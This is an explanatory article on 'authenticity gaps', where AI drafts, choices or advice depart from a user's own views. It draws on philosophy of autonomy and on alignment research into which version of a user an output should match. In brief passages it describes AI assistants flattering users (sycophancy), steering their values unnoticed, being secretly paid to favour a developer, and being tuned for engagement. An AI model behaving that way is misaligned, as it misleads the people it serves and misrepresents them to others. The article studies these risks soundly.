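# Authenticity gaps between AI outputs and what users prefer, believe and value

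## What an authenticity gap is

An authenticity gap is a difference between what an AI says, recommends or chooses and what its user prefers, believes or values. A woman asks for help with a difficult email and gets a draft much warmer than she feels. A shopping assistant picks the cheapest kettle for a man who would have paid more for a quiet one. Such gaps have more chances to arise as more people write with AI. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 17% of Americans use AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% a year earlier, though about half never do.

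A preference, belief, value or act is authentic, as the term is used here, when it is the person's own. Accounts differ on what makes it so, but one can describe a gap without settling that question. A gap does not in itself show that anything has gone wrong, because an assistant whose advice never differed from what its user already thought would be of little use.

### Preferences, beliefs and values

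The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A belief is the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it at the time. The encyclopedia points out that much of what people believe is mundane, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk.

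Values are broader than preferences. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist whose theory of basic values many researchers use, describes them in *Understanding values* (2022) as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. An AI draft can therefore support both jobs and wildlife, as the user does, but rank them differently when the two conflict. Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would promote one cherished value but harm another. If that is right, a user may well miss a sentence that puts her values in the wrong order, because nothing in it forces her to choose between them.

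The same complaint can reflect several of these differences. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, gives the hypothetical example of someone who applies for a place with an essay that AI helped to write and objects that it "does not sound like me". The essay may make the applicant seem more confident than intended. It may string past experiences into a career story the applicant does not recognise, which is closer to a difference in belief. Or it may dwell on prestigious achievements and leave out the experiences the applicant cares about, which is a difference in values. Toning down the adjectives would help with the first problem but not the other two.

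### The standard of comparison

Finding a gap requires comparing the output with a specific version of the user's preferences, beliefs or values, such as what she says, what she does, or what she would endorse on reflection. This version is the standard of comparison. A complete claim about a gap has the form "output $O$ departs from the view of user $U$ by standard $S$", and changing $S$ can change whether there is a gap.

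An authenticity gap can appear when AI text is compared with the writer's own words, yet disappear when the writer judges which text better reflects their opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political questions, then edit AI-generated paragraphs on the same questions until the text reflected their opinion. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs came from AI, rated the writers as more extreme in the AI versions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they did not want AI to have that effect. Röttger and colleagues call such a systematic difference in how a person comes across a distortion.

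The same is true of style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-generated text towards their personal style and judged the result just as representative of that style as comparison texts they had written themselves. Software that converts texts into numbers and measures how similar they are still found traces of the model's style in the edited text. The paper leaves open the possibility that people notice different aspects of style from those the software measures, so that neither is wrong. This seems at least as likely as the participants being mistaken.

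Users can be satisfied with an output even when they notice an authenticity gap. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a language model for an essay reported that it was less in their own voice than did participants who wrote without one, but they were about as satisfied with it. A satisfaction score would not have revealed this gap.

Sometimes a user has no preference to compare the output with. A traveller who wants the nine o'clock train has no need to rank the other four. If the nine o'clock sells out and a booking agent puts her on the 10:15, the agent has not gone against her preference among the remaining trains, because she had none. She may form one later, on the platform. A preference that forms when someone is asked or has to choose is called a constructed preference. Constructed preferences make a gap harder to measure because measuring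 a preference may create it.

### Writing, choosing and advising

AI systems produce authenticity gaps in three roles. They write in the user's name, for example an email to a landlord. They choose for the user, for example by booking a hotel or filling a grocery basket. They also advise the user, for example on whether to take a job in another city. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of US adults, found that 20% of those asked had used AI to write an email to someone and 25% to get advice on a personal matter. Another 30% had used it for product recommendations, which leave the final choice to the user.

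The roles differ in whom or what the output affects first. When an AI writes in the user's name, other people read the text and take it as hers. When it chooses for her, the choice takes effect in the world, often before she has looked at the alternatives. When it advises her, the advice reaches only her, and a gap in it has no further effect until she acts on the advice or comes to agree with it.

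*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, gives an example that can illustrate all three roles. Someone is deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest. Suppose she lives nearby, values the forest, and asks an AI assistant for help with a public comment on the plan.

An authenticity gap can arise when an AI assistant writes for someone. A woman who is short of time has an assistant draft her comment to the council on a development project, and she sends it unedited. The draft welcomes the project on condition that the developer plants trees elsewhere. That is not her position, but the council now counts her as a conditional supporter. In Sharma and colleagues' account, such misrepresentation may result from error or manipulation. Either way, she still understands the facts and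 knows what matters to her, but the comment written for her doesn't express it.

The assistant in their example doesn't choose anything, but the example could easily include a choice. Suppose the council offers three layouts for the site on an online form, and the resident tells her assistant to fill it in. The assistant ticks the layout with the most housing and the least woodland. She might have noticed something wrong in the wording of a draft, but a ticked box gives her no wording to check, and she may never open the other two layouts.

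She might also ask an assistant for advice before she writes or ticks anything. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. The assistant may lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she may have the facts right, but the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. They add "or vice versa" to both descriptions. Whether there is a gap does not depend on who is right about the forest, so an assistant that talked a supporter of new housing into defending the trees would raise the same concern.

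### Two ways for a gap to close

Suppose the advice works, and a week later the resident thinks housing should come first. She asks for a comment saying so, and the draft matches her view exactly. There is no gap between the draft and what she thinks now, but the gap between the draft and what she thought a week ago is as wide as it would have been if the assistant had written the same draft then.

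A gap can close because the output changes to match the user's view, as when she rewrites the draft, tells the assistant that it has her wrong, or uses a system that asks for her position before it writes. It can also close because her view changes to match the output. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be her views before and after the exchange, and let $o_0$ and $o_1$ be the first and last outputs. If only the output changed, then $o_1 = u_1 = u_0$. If only her view changed, then $o_1 = u_1 = o_0$. Since $o_1 = u_1$ in both cases, anyone who looks only at the end of the exchange cannot tell which one changed.

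To tell whether a gap closed because the output moved toward the user's view or the user moved toward the output, researchers need a record of the user's view from before the AI system produced anything. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with each proposition and write their own paragraph before any AI text appeared. If researchers only ask users afterwards whether the output represents them, they will count cases where the output changed the user's view as a good fit.

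This doesn't mean that the user should always keep her original view. If the assistant shows the resident a sound survey of the site and she changes her mind, most people would say that she has learned something. Sharma and colleagues look at whether a person ends up with accurate beliefs, and with judgements and actions in line with her own values. They don't count a change in behaviour, or deference to someone else's judgement, as a harm in itself. Cases in which the person's values have changed are harder, because the verdict depends on what makes a value hers.

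### Factual error, honesty and authentic art

Gaps are easy to confuse with factual mistakes because the two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the resident already believes, wrongly, that the site is scrubland, a draft that repeats this is false but matches her beliefs, so there is no gap. If the assistant corrects her, its output is true but differs from what she believes, and she should be glad of that gap. Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction between inaccurate belief and inauthentic value judgement, because a person can judge and act in full accord with her values while badly misunderstanding the world. The distinction between gaps and mistakes blurs if an output ought to match what the user would believe with good information, because a factual error about the forest is then also a gap.

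An AI system can be honest and still produce an authenticity gap. Honesty concerns whether the system's statements match what it takes to be true, so far as it takes anything to be true. An assistant that openly ranked housing above woodland could be honest, but its advice would still be far from the resident's values. Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, instead keeps the output close to the user's views. When the assistant writes a comment in the resident's name, its own opinion of the forest matters little, because readers will attribute every sentence to her.

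Whether a picture or song made with AI counts as authentic art is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) lists a strong sense of "authentic", "of undisputed origin or authorship", and a weaker one, "faithful to an original". Disputes over AI art are largely about origin, while an authenticity gap is closer to a failure of faithfulness, with the person as the original. A machine could write every word of the resident's comment and leave no gap, provided the comment put her position as she would put it. Someone might still object, on grounds of authorship, that she should have written it herself.

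### How assistants are trained

The assistants in these examples run on large language models. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection of other people's writing. The trained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it doesn't yet work well as an assistant, so the developers tune it. People rate or compare its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their judgments to predict which outputs people prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues, who call the reward model a preference model, note that training now often includes synthetic examples generated from a written description of how the assistant should behave, but that human feedback is still central.

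The resident is at most one of a great many voices in any of this. The assistant's information about her and her forest comes from what she types and whatever the product has stored about her.

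## What makes a preference, belief or value a person's own

Suppose the resident keeps thinking about the draft that welcomed the development on condition that the developer plants trees elsewhere. She did not hold that position when she asked for help, but she likes it and comes to hold it, as people in experiments with AI writing tools have sometimes done. A month later she defends it at a public meeting, arguing that the town is short of homes and that a wood another developer replanted nearby is doing well. Is the opinion her own?

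Philosophers have mostly studied what makes an attitude a person's own through cases of drug addiction, hypnosis and oppressive marriage. They disagree about whether the answer depends on what the person now thinks of the attitude, how she came to have it, whether anyone wronged her along the way, or the relationships that formed her.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want cigarettes is a second-order one. On Frankfurt's account, a desire that moves someone to act is her own if and only if she wants it to be the desire that moves her.

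Frankfurt explains this with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When the craving moves him to take the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is just as addicted, but he is glad of it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a page from the philosophy programme at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if he ever lost it. His craving is therefore his own, even though he could not have resisted it. The third, a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, so a system that learned only from their behaviour would record the same revealed preference for each.

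The test applies to more than cravings. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) describes people approving or disapproving of what they notice themselves feeling, and wanting either to remain the sort of person they see themselves to be or to change. The test fits factual beliefs less easily. A woman may wish she didn't believe that her brother lied to her, yet the belief is hers because the evidence convinced her. The test fits opinions about what ought to happen better, since the resident can ask herself whether she wants her opinion to guide her vote.

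Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are themselves just desires. If a first-order desire needs a second-order desire to approve it, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on without end. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the problem to two senses of "higher". A second-order desire is higher in the sense that it is about another desire. Frankfurt also needs it to have more authority than that desire, but he doesn't seem to explain why it should.

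Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to a desire, so that no further question arises. Peeters notes that he later admitted this idea was obscure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains more clearly that stopping is not arbitrary if the person judges that further reflection would confirm her decision. For example, someone who has checked a sum twice could check it again, but she has a good reason not to. This seems a fair answer to the regress, but it assumes that the standards a person reflects by are sound, and somebody may have tampered with those too.

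### How the endorsement came about

Marilyn Friedman describes a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly desires not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong second-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. By Frankfurt's test, the obedience is her own and the reluctance is alien to her. Friedman thinks the woman might well be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees because the woman's second-order desire looks like the product of brainwashing.

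Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and does so in a way that meets certain procedural constraints. On this account, a motive is a person's own if she identifies with it on critical reflection and no outside influence has subverted her capacity to reflect. Dworkin calls the second requirement "procedural independence". Hypnosis and subliminal messages violate it, but a good education does not, even though it also changes how a person reflects.

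*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) presents this as one of two ways to answer the regress. Frankfurt looks for a structure of desires that can settle the matter by itself, while Dworkin and Christman look at how the person arrived at her attitudes.

Dworkin admits that he has no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. He gives examples, but they don't settle new cases. For instance, if an assistant offers a user three sound arguments for a plan and leaves out the best argument against it, it is unclear whether it has subverted her reflection or improved it less than it could have. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's requirements and still are not autonomous. A defender can reply that the requirement is right but incomplete, and much of the later work is an attempt to complete it.

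John Christman proposes judging whether a desire is a person's own by its history, roughly by whether she would reject it on learning how it arose. Colburn (2015) lists the full conditions in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*. In summary, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she been aware of it. In either case, nothing must have limited her self-reflection, she must have reflected at least minimally rationally and without deceiving herself, and her present desires must not conflict in ways that significantly affect her behaviour.

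Christman's test of history is whether a person would object to what caused her desire. A desire can pass this test despite having outside causes. Every value has them, since nobody picks the parents, the schools or the century that gave her the values she starts with. Colburn's examples show why this test is more sensible than requiring a desire to be free of outside causes. Hearing Handel's music causes him to want to hear more of it, and a friend may have lent him the CD precisely to get him hooked, yet neither fact makes the preference any less his. If that is right, an opinion that came from a machine can still be a person's own.

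Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) presents a harder case for Christman. A woman in a strongly patriarchal society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this, approves of preferring it, and has no attitude that conflicts with it. She might well approve of the upbringing that made her this way. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, not more. He calls such cases "deep oppression". They count against any account on which ownership depends only on the person's own attitudes, including Frankfurt's and Christman's.

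Christman accepts that oppression can be consistent with autonomy. One reason to agree is that the alternative lets outsiders tell a woman that what she wants is not really hers. Enoch replies that he is faulting her situation, not her, and that his verdict doesn't by itself give anyone the right to interfere. He says she still has sovereignty, meaning the last word over her own life, but lacks nonalienation, meaning living by commitments that are truly her own.

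### Wanting less because less is on offer

The hungry woman's preference is what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted to the options available. Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knowingly trains herself to want what she can get. He thinks only the fox's kind of change is bad for autonomy.

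Something similar could happen with an AI assistant. A man likes to put dry jokes in his emails, but his assistant never writes a good one. After some months he decides that jokes in emails are unprofessional, so the assistant's drafts now suit him perfectly.

Enoch shows that real cases are harder to identify than the fable suggests. He describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she finds that she lacks the talent to compose great music, she chooses philosophy. If she is merely choosing it over law, her preferences haven't changed. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above the musical career she cannot have. Even then, it isn't adaptive if she has learned something that makes music less attractive, such as that she would lose friends by pursuing it. The man with the emails may likewise still enjoy jokes but not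 have time to write his own, in which case he has knowingly settled for second best.

Enoch points out that a preference that really is adaptive often responds to the wrong kind of reason. The teenager will be happier if she stops longing for music, but that doesn't make music less worth wanting. If she stops for that reason, she is like someone who believes that the number of stars is even because she was paid to. This is a point about rationality, and Enoch denies that it shows the preference is not hers. Adapting can be the best thing a person can do, and it may be how she survives oppression.

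Colburn thinks adaptive preferences fail to be the person's own because of how they are explained. In his 2015 chapter, a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. An explanation here is a set of true statements that, together with general laws, make the preference inevitable. It is covert if the person does not believe all of those statements and could not believe them while they remained the explanation. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has a covert explanation, because he can't think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing that they are sour. Someone engaged in character planning, who deliberately changes what she wants, knows why her wants are changing, so her new preferences count as authentic.

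Colburn's criterion also shows what Dworkin's examples have in common, since hypnosis and subliminal messages work only while the person is unaware of their effect on her. Colburn discusses a cinema that flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for the audience to see. (The marketing researcher behind this famous story later admitted faking the evidence.) If a woman in the audience learns why she wants ice cream, her desire may disappear, or it may persist as a craving she rejects. Or she may find that she has independent reasons for wanting ice cream, in which case the adverts no longer explain her preference.

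A preference can pass the test even if the person can't explain it. If Colburn wakes up wanting to climb Ben Nevis and can't work out why, the preference may still be authentic, because nothing prevents him from finding out. A preference can also be authentic if it is stupid or malicious. The main difficulty is applying the test in practice, because knowing whether an explanation is covert requires knowing what the person would do on discovering it, and most people never discover it.

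Enoch's own proposal is that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. The graver the injustice and the larger its part in forming the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. The fox's new preference is therefore less than fully autonomous in this sense only if someone wrongfully took the grapes away from him. The words "in the appropriate way" exclude preferences that an injustice produces only by accident. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano and the man comes to love playing it, that love is still his own. Enoch admits he can't say exactly where this line falls.

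He also considers the worry that, on a broad enough theory of injustice, very few of anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous. He replies that this would be sad but not implausible, and that the complaint is more about politics than about his theory. Someone can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how injustice shaped it and then endorsing it, provided that injustice has not shaped her reasons for endorsing it in the same way.

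Colburn and Enoch can disagree about whether a preference is authentic. Suppose a woman sees that sexism blocks her way to the top of her company, and deliberately teaches herself to want a less senior job. Colburn would count her preference as authentic because she knows why she has it, and would treat the sexism as a separate complaint. Enoch would take the sexism itself as a reason to doubt that the preference is fully hers, although knowing about the sexism may help her make it so.

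### Selves made in relationships

On all these accounts, we start with a person and then work out which of her attitudes are her own. Charles Taylor doubts that the person comes first. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), he argues that people acquire the languages in which they understand themselves by talking with others who matter to them, and that they keep defining themselves in dialogue, and sometimes in struggle, with those people all their lives. On this view, a value is a person's own if it expresses who she is, as she has come to understand this through dialogue, and responds to something that matters whether or not she chooses it. When a moral source outside a person fits her, Taylor says it "resonates" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

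In Taylor's account, resonance is more than whatever feels right at the time, because feeling or choosing cannot by itself make something important. Nobody can make wiggling her toes in warm mud the most significant act of her life just by deciding that it is. Importance depends on a background of shared questions, such as what people owe to each other or to nature. The distinction matters for AI outputs because developers train assistants on what people like, and a well-written draft may feel right to almost anyone. But a graceful paragraph about a forest does address shared questions of this kind, and Taylor's test cannot settle whether a reader who likes it has found her own view in it or merely enjoyed the prose.

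Relational accounts go further and treat the self as an ongoing process with no finished core. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) hold that preferences and interests arise from a person's exchanges with people, places and tools, and do not exist before them. They give no exact test of ownership, but their discussion suggests that a preference is a person's own if it grows out of relationships in which she takes an active part in becoming who she is.

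They then ask what happens when generative AI "intercepts" that process, meaning that it anticipates what the person would otherwise have initiated. They look for this in what she produces, the context she acts in, and how she relates to herself. A model that writes from a short prompt makes many of the small choices of wording and association that would otherwise show a writer's history. A phone assistant that tells her when to leave for a meeting spares her a search through her calendar, email and a map, but she also takes less part in connecting these things. A companion chatbot optimised for engagement might bring out desires that she would never have formed in her other relationships.

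Schiller and colleagues see two ways this could develop. An assistant might learn a person's existing preferences and keep feeding them back to her, making it harder for her to realise that she wants something different. They call the result the "essentialist self 2.0". Or the assistant might exploit the fact that her preferences can change, and keep adapting to hold her attention. The essentialist self is a bigger problem for anyone who simply aims to close authenticity gaps, because the assistant's outputs could match her past preferences exactly and still harm her.

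Schiller and colleagues also apply Frankfurt's example of the addicts to AI. They ask whether someone who gets an accurate plan of action from an assistant, or has the assistant carry it out, identifies with the action as her own and will take responsibility if it goes wrong. They argue from philosophy and announced products and did no user study of their own, so these are possibilities to investigate rather than findings.

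If every relationship helps to make the self, it is hard to see how any relationship could distort it. A bullying husband shapes his wife's preferences just as a good friend does. Schiller and colleagues grant that some of these influences support well-being and equality more than others, but knowing which influences are good for her doesn't tell us which preferences are her own. Andrea Westlund offers a better reply by requiring that a person be ready to answer for her commitments when others question them. Enoch doubts that this rules out deep oppression, and he may be right, since someone can learn to recite a justification along with the commitments themselves.

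### Doubts about authenticity itself

Some philosophers would abandon the idea of authenticity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lauren Bialystok argues that authenticity requires a "true self" with an essence, and that current accounts have failed to make sense of such a self. Simon Feldman recommends abandoning the ideal because it rests on confusions, such as the assumption that gut feelings reveal a person's values. Michel Foucault thought people should create themselves like a work of art rather than search for a hidden self. Richard Rorty considered it a myth that people can discover a truth about themselves that was there all along.

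Colburn wants to keep the concept of authenticity, but he agrees that appealing to a true self doesn't help define it. If a person's true self is made up of her authentic preferences, the definition is circular. If her true self exists before any of her preferences, someone has to explain what it is, how anyone could know about it, and why it should have authority over what she wants.

These arguments seem strong against the view that people have a hidden core, but they are much weaker against the other accounts. Frankfurt's account depends only on a person's attitudes about their own attitudes, Christman's on an attitude's history, and Colburn's on its explanation. One can agree with Rorty that there is nothing hidden to discover and still hold that the unwilling addict's craving is not his own.

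Another doubt is whether authenticity adds anything to autonomy. Marina Oshana argues that a person can be autonomous without endorsing central aspects of her identity, and may live with the ambivalence of knowing that they contradict how she sees herself. If Oshana is right, people can govern themselves without the kind of endorsement Frankfurt describes, and a sceptic may wonder why anyone who has autonomy should also want that endorsement.

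Defenders answer that a person can also be autonomous without being authentic. A woman might freely choose a legal career, for reasons she accepts, and find after ten years that it has never felt like her life. She governs herself, but something is missing, and "authenticity" is a natural word for it. The dispute is partly about words. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as concerning "the independence and authenticity of the desires" that move people to act, which makes authenticity part of autonomy rather than a competing ideal.

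### The adopted opinion

Whether the resident's view is her own depends on the details. Suppose nobody set the assistant to favour developers, and she knows that she first met the idea of conditional support in an AI draft. Suppose also that before the meeting she visited the replanted wood and read about the town's housing. She had done neither when she first approved the draft, and that kind of approval need not involve any reflection.

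By Frankfurt's test, the opinion is hers because she likes it and wants it to guide what she says and how she votes. It doesn't matter where she found it or, oddly, what her reasons for it are. It would have been just as much hers on the first afternoon, before she could defend it, if she had taken the same attitude to it then.

On Dworkin's account, it also matters whether the assistant interfered with her ability to reflect. Her reasons are some evidence that it did not, and her visit to the wood is better evidence, because what she found there did not come from the assistant. If all her reasons had come from the same conversation as the opinion, the answer would be less certain.

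Christman asks whether she would mind how she came to hold the opinion. Suppose she learned that when she asked for help with a comment, the model produced a compromise because its training had rewarded agreeable, balanced text. If she doesn't mind, the opinion is hers, but if she is dismayed and feels that she was steered, it probably is not. However, she doesn't know this part of the history, and quite possibly nobody can reconstruct it for a particular sentence.

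For Colburn, whether the opinion is authentic depends on what explains it now. If she holds it because of the housing and the replanted wood, it is authentic, like the desire for ice cream that survives on independent reasons, and the draft is merely where she came across it. But perhaps she holds it because she once sent it to the council under her own name and would be embarrassed to take it back, and she could not go on believing it if she saw this. Then the explanation is covert, and the opinion isn't authentic however well she argues for it. The two cases would look the same at the meeting, but a difference might show later. If the replanted trees die and she at once finds another reason for the same conclusion, her original reasons were probably not why she still held it.

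Enoch discusses a similar case in a footnote, where someone takes a false moral belief from a mistaken book and no injustice is involved. He thinks this need not be a failure of autonomy, but he isn't sure that answer is satisfactory. An assistant that nobody has rigged is much like the book, whether or not the resident's opinion is mistaken. If the developer had secretly paid for the assistant to favour its projects, the resident would have good grounds to say that the developer had wronged her. On Enoch's account, her opinion would then be less fully her own, even if she gave the same reasons for it. She could still make it her own by learning about the payment, thinking again and deciding that she agrees.

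On the relational view, other people had also shaped her earlier opposition, perhaps neighbours or whoever wrote a campaign leaflet, so the draft did not displace an untouched opinion. It counts in her favour that she took the new opinion to other people and answered for it, which would also satisfy Westlund and partly satisfy Taylor. Schiller and colleagues' worry applies more to someone who asks an assistant about the forest before thinking about it. The draft then reaches her when she would have begun to form a view, and she may never find out what she would have come to think.

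## Which version of the user an output should match

A man asks his AI assistant to help him stop scrolling on his phone late at night. He says he wants to be asleep by eleven. Nine nights out of ten, he dismisses the assistant's reminder and watches short videos until one. It is now ten past eleven and he is watching again. The assistant could close the app, find him a better video, suggest a limit of twenty minutes or leave him alone.

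According to Frankfurt, the man's desire to sleep is his own if it is the desire he wants to act on. But the assistant has no direct access to which desire he identifies with. It has his request, a record of what he does, and whatever it can infer from these about what he would want on reflection or hopes to become. An output could be compared with any of these four, which conflict in this case.

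### Four standards

The man's stated preference is to stop. Matching stated preferences is the easiest standard to apply, and he can correct the assistant by saying something else. But at ten past eleven he types "five more minutes", which is also a stated preference. An assistant that always follows his latest statement will never help him stop, while one that follows his first needs a reason to put what he said at seven in the evening above what he says after eleven.

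His revealed preference is to keep watching. Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model they most often use. It assumes that people tend to choose what they value most but sometimes slip. The probability that someone chooses option $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

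where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best. If the man watches on nine nights for every one on which he sleeps, then $\beta\,(U_{\text{watch}} - U_{\text{sleep}}) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The model concludes that he values watching more and treats the early night as the slip. It has no way to represent someone who makes the same mistake nearly every night.

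A more elaborate model could allow for regular mistakes, but behaviour alone does not show which choices are the mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out that a person is systematically acting against his own preferences. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. The man planned his bedtime over dinner and barely thought about the next video, so this assumption would favour sleep. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people's surroundings may also constrain what they do (the man's neighbour might play music until one, for example), or that they may be trading one value against another.

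Another standard is what he would prefer if he knew the relevant facts and had thought it through. He might learn that tiredness explains his bad temper at work and want to stop even more, or he might realise that this is the only time he has to himself and decide that it is worth being tired. This standard corrects for ignorance and haste, but nobody can observe what he would prefer, so the assistant has to predict it. The man will find a wrong prediction hard to dispute, because the assistant can treat his objection as what he thinks before reflecting.

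Finally, an output could match the values he aspires to. Suppose he would like to be someone who reads novels in bed, but novels still bore him. Knowing this about himself, he might prefer the videos but want to become someone who wouldn't. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for matching aspirations, partly because training on human feedback often produces sycophancy and averages away contested judgements. But aspirations can be vague, contradictory or romanticised, as Lang (2025) notes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, and they change.

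*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers that differ in time horizon and level of abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. The answer probably depends on the task. If the assistant is writing a letter to the man's employer, the letter should usually match what he says he thinks, because he will have to answer for it. With the scrolling, he has asked for help against some of his own choices, so matching those choices would defeat the request.

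### The case against matching preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers often use preferences as a substitute for them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and argue that preferences are the wrong target.

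One argument from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference contains too little information, because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. If the man picks a documentary over a comedy, he may want to learn something or he may be tired of that comedian, and the two reasons lead to different recommendations tomorrow. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. A system that learned only the rankings would have trouble extending them to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

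Sometimes people also have no ranking for a system to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small pay rise in the second country would decide the matter, but in her case it might not. A system that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because one number must be higher than the other or the two must be equal.

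Their remaining objection is that people's preferences change for reasons other than learning. People drift, take up new ways of life on purpose, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If a person's preferences changed only because she learned more, a system could aim at what she would want with full information. But after these other changes, her later preferences need not be better informed than her earlier ones, so more information doesn't determine which the system should serve.

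Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming instead for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. For the man with the phone, this ideal would rule out finding him a better video and might favour occasionally asking whether the plan still stands.

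A defender of preferences can reply that they work well enough for most of what people ask assistants to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. The defender could also argue that richer models of preference, which allow for missing rankings and changes of mind, would meet many of the objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that these models would help, but think they still treat preferences as basic even though values and norms produce them.

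Another reply is that preferences still matter because people have to use them to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that when people rate an AI system's answers as helpful or harmless, they are judging them against a standard, and their ratings are evidence about that standard. This seems right about ratings, but people will still disagree about the standard. Some will think a good assistant should close the app at eleven, and others that it should leave that choice to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle such questions collectively. Li warns that the results may then depend on which communities have the means to deliberate, which could worsen existing inequalities.

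The proposal is more convincing as an account of how an assistant should behave than as a replacement for the standards above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Their ideal specifies what the assistant should do when the man's request and his behaviour conflict, but anyone measuring an authenticity gap still has to choose which of the two to compare the output with.

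### Preferences that form in the asking

All four standards assume that the person has, or would have, a preference that doesn't depend on how someone asks. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) gave early evidence that this assumption can fail. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

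Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) later put a higher price on the other one, which they would not have done if both answers came from one underlying preference. They had not been indifferent, since they rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The relative size of the prizes affected which bet students would pay more for but not which they chose, while the relative size of the losses affected their choices but not their prices.

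Carelessness is an obvious alternative explanation, so in a third experiment 14 students played for real money, with long instructions and three chances to answer. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times while asking 400 points for it and between 500 and 650 for the riskier one. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

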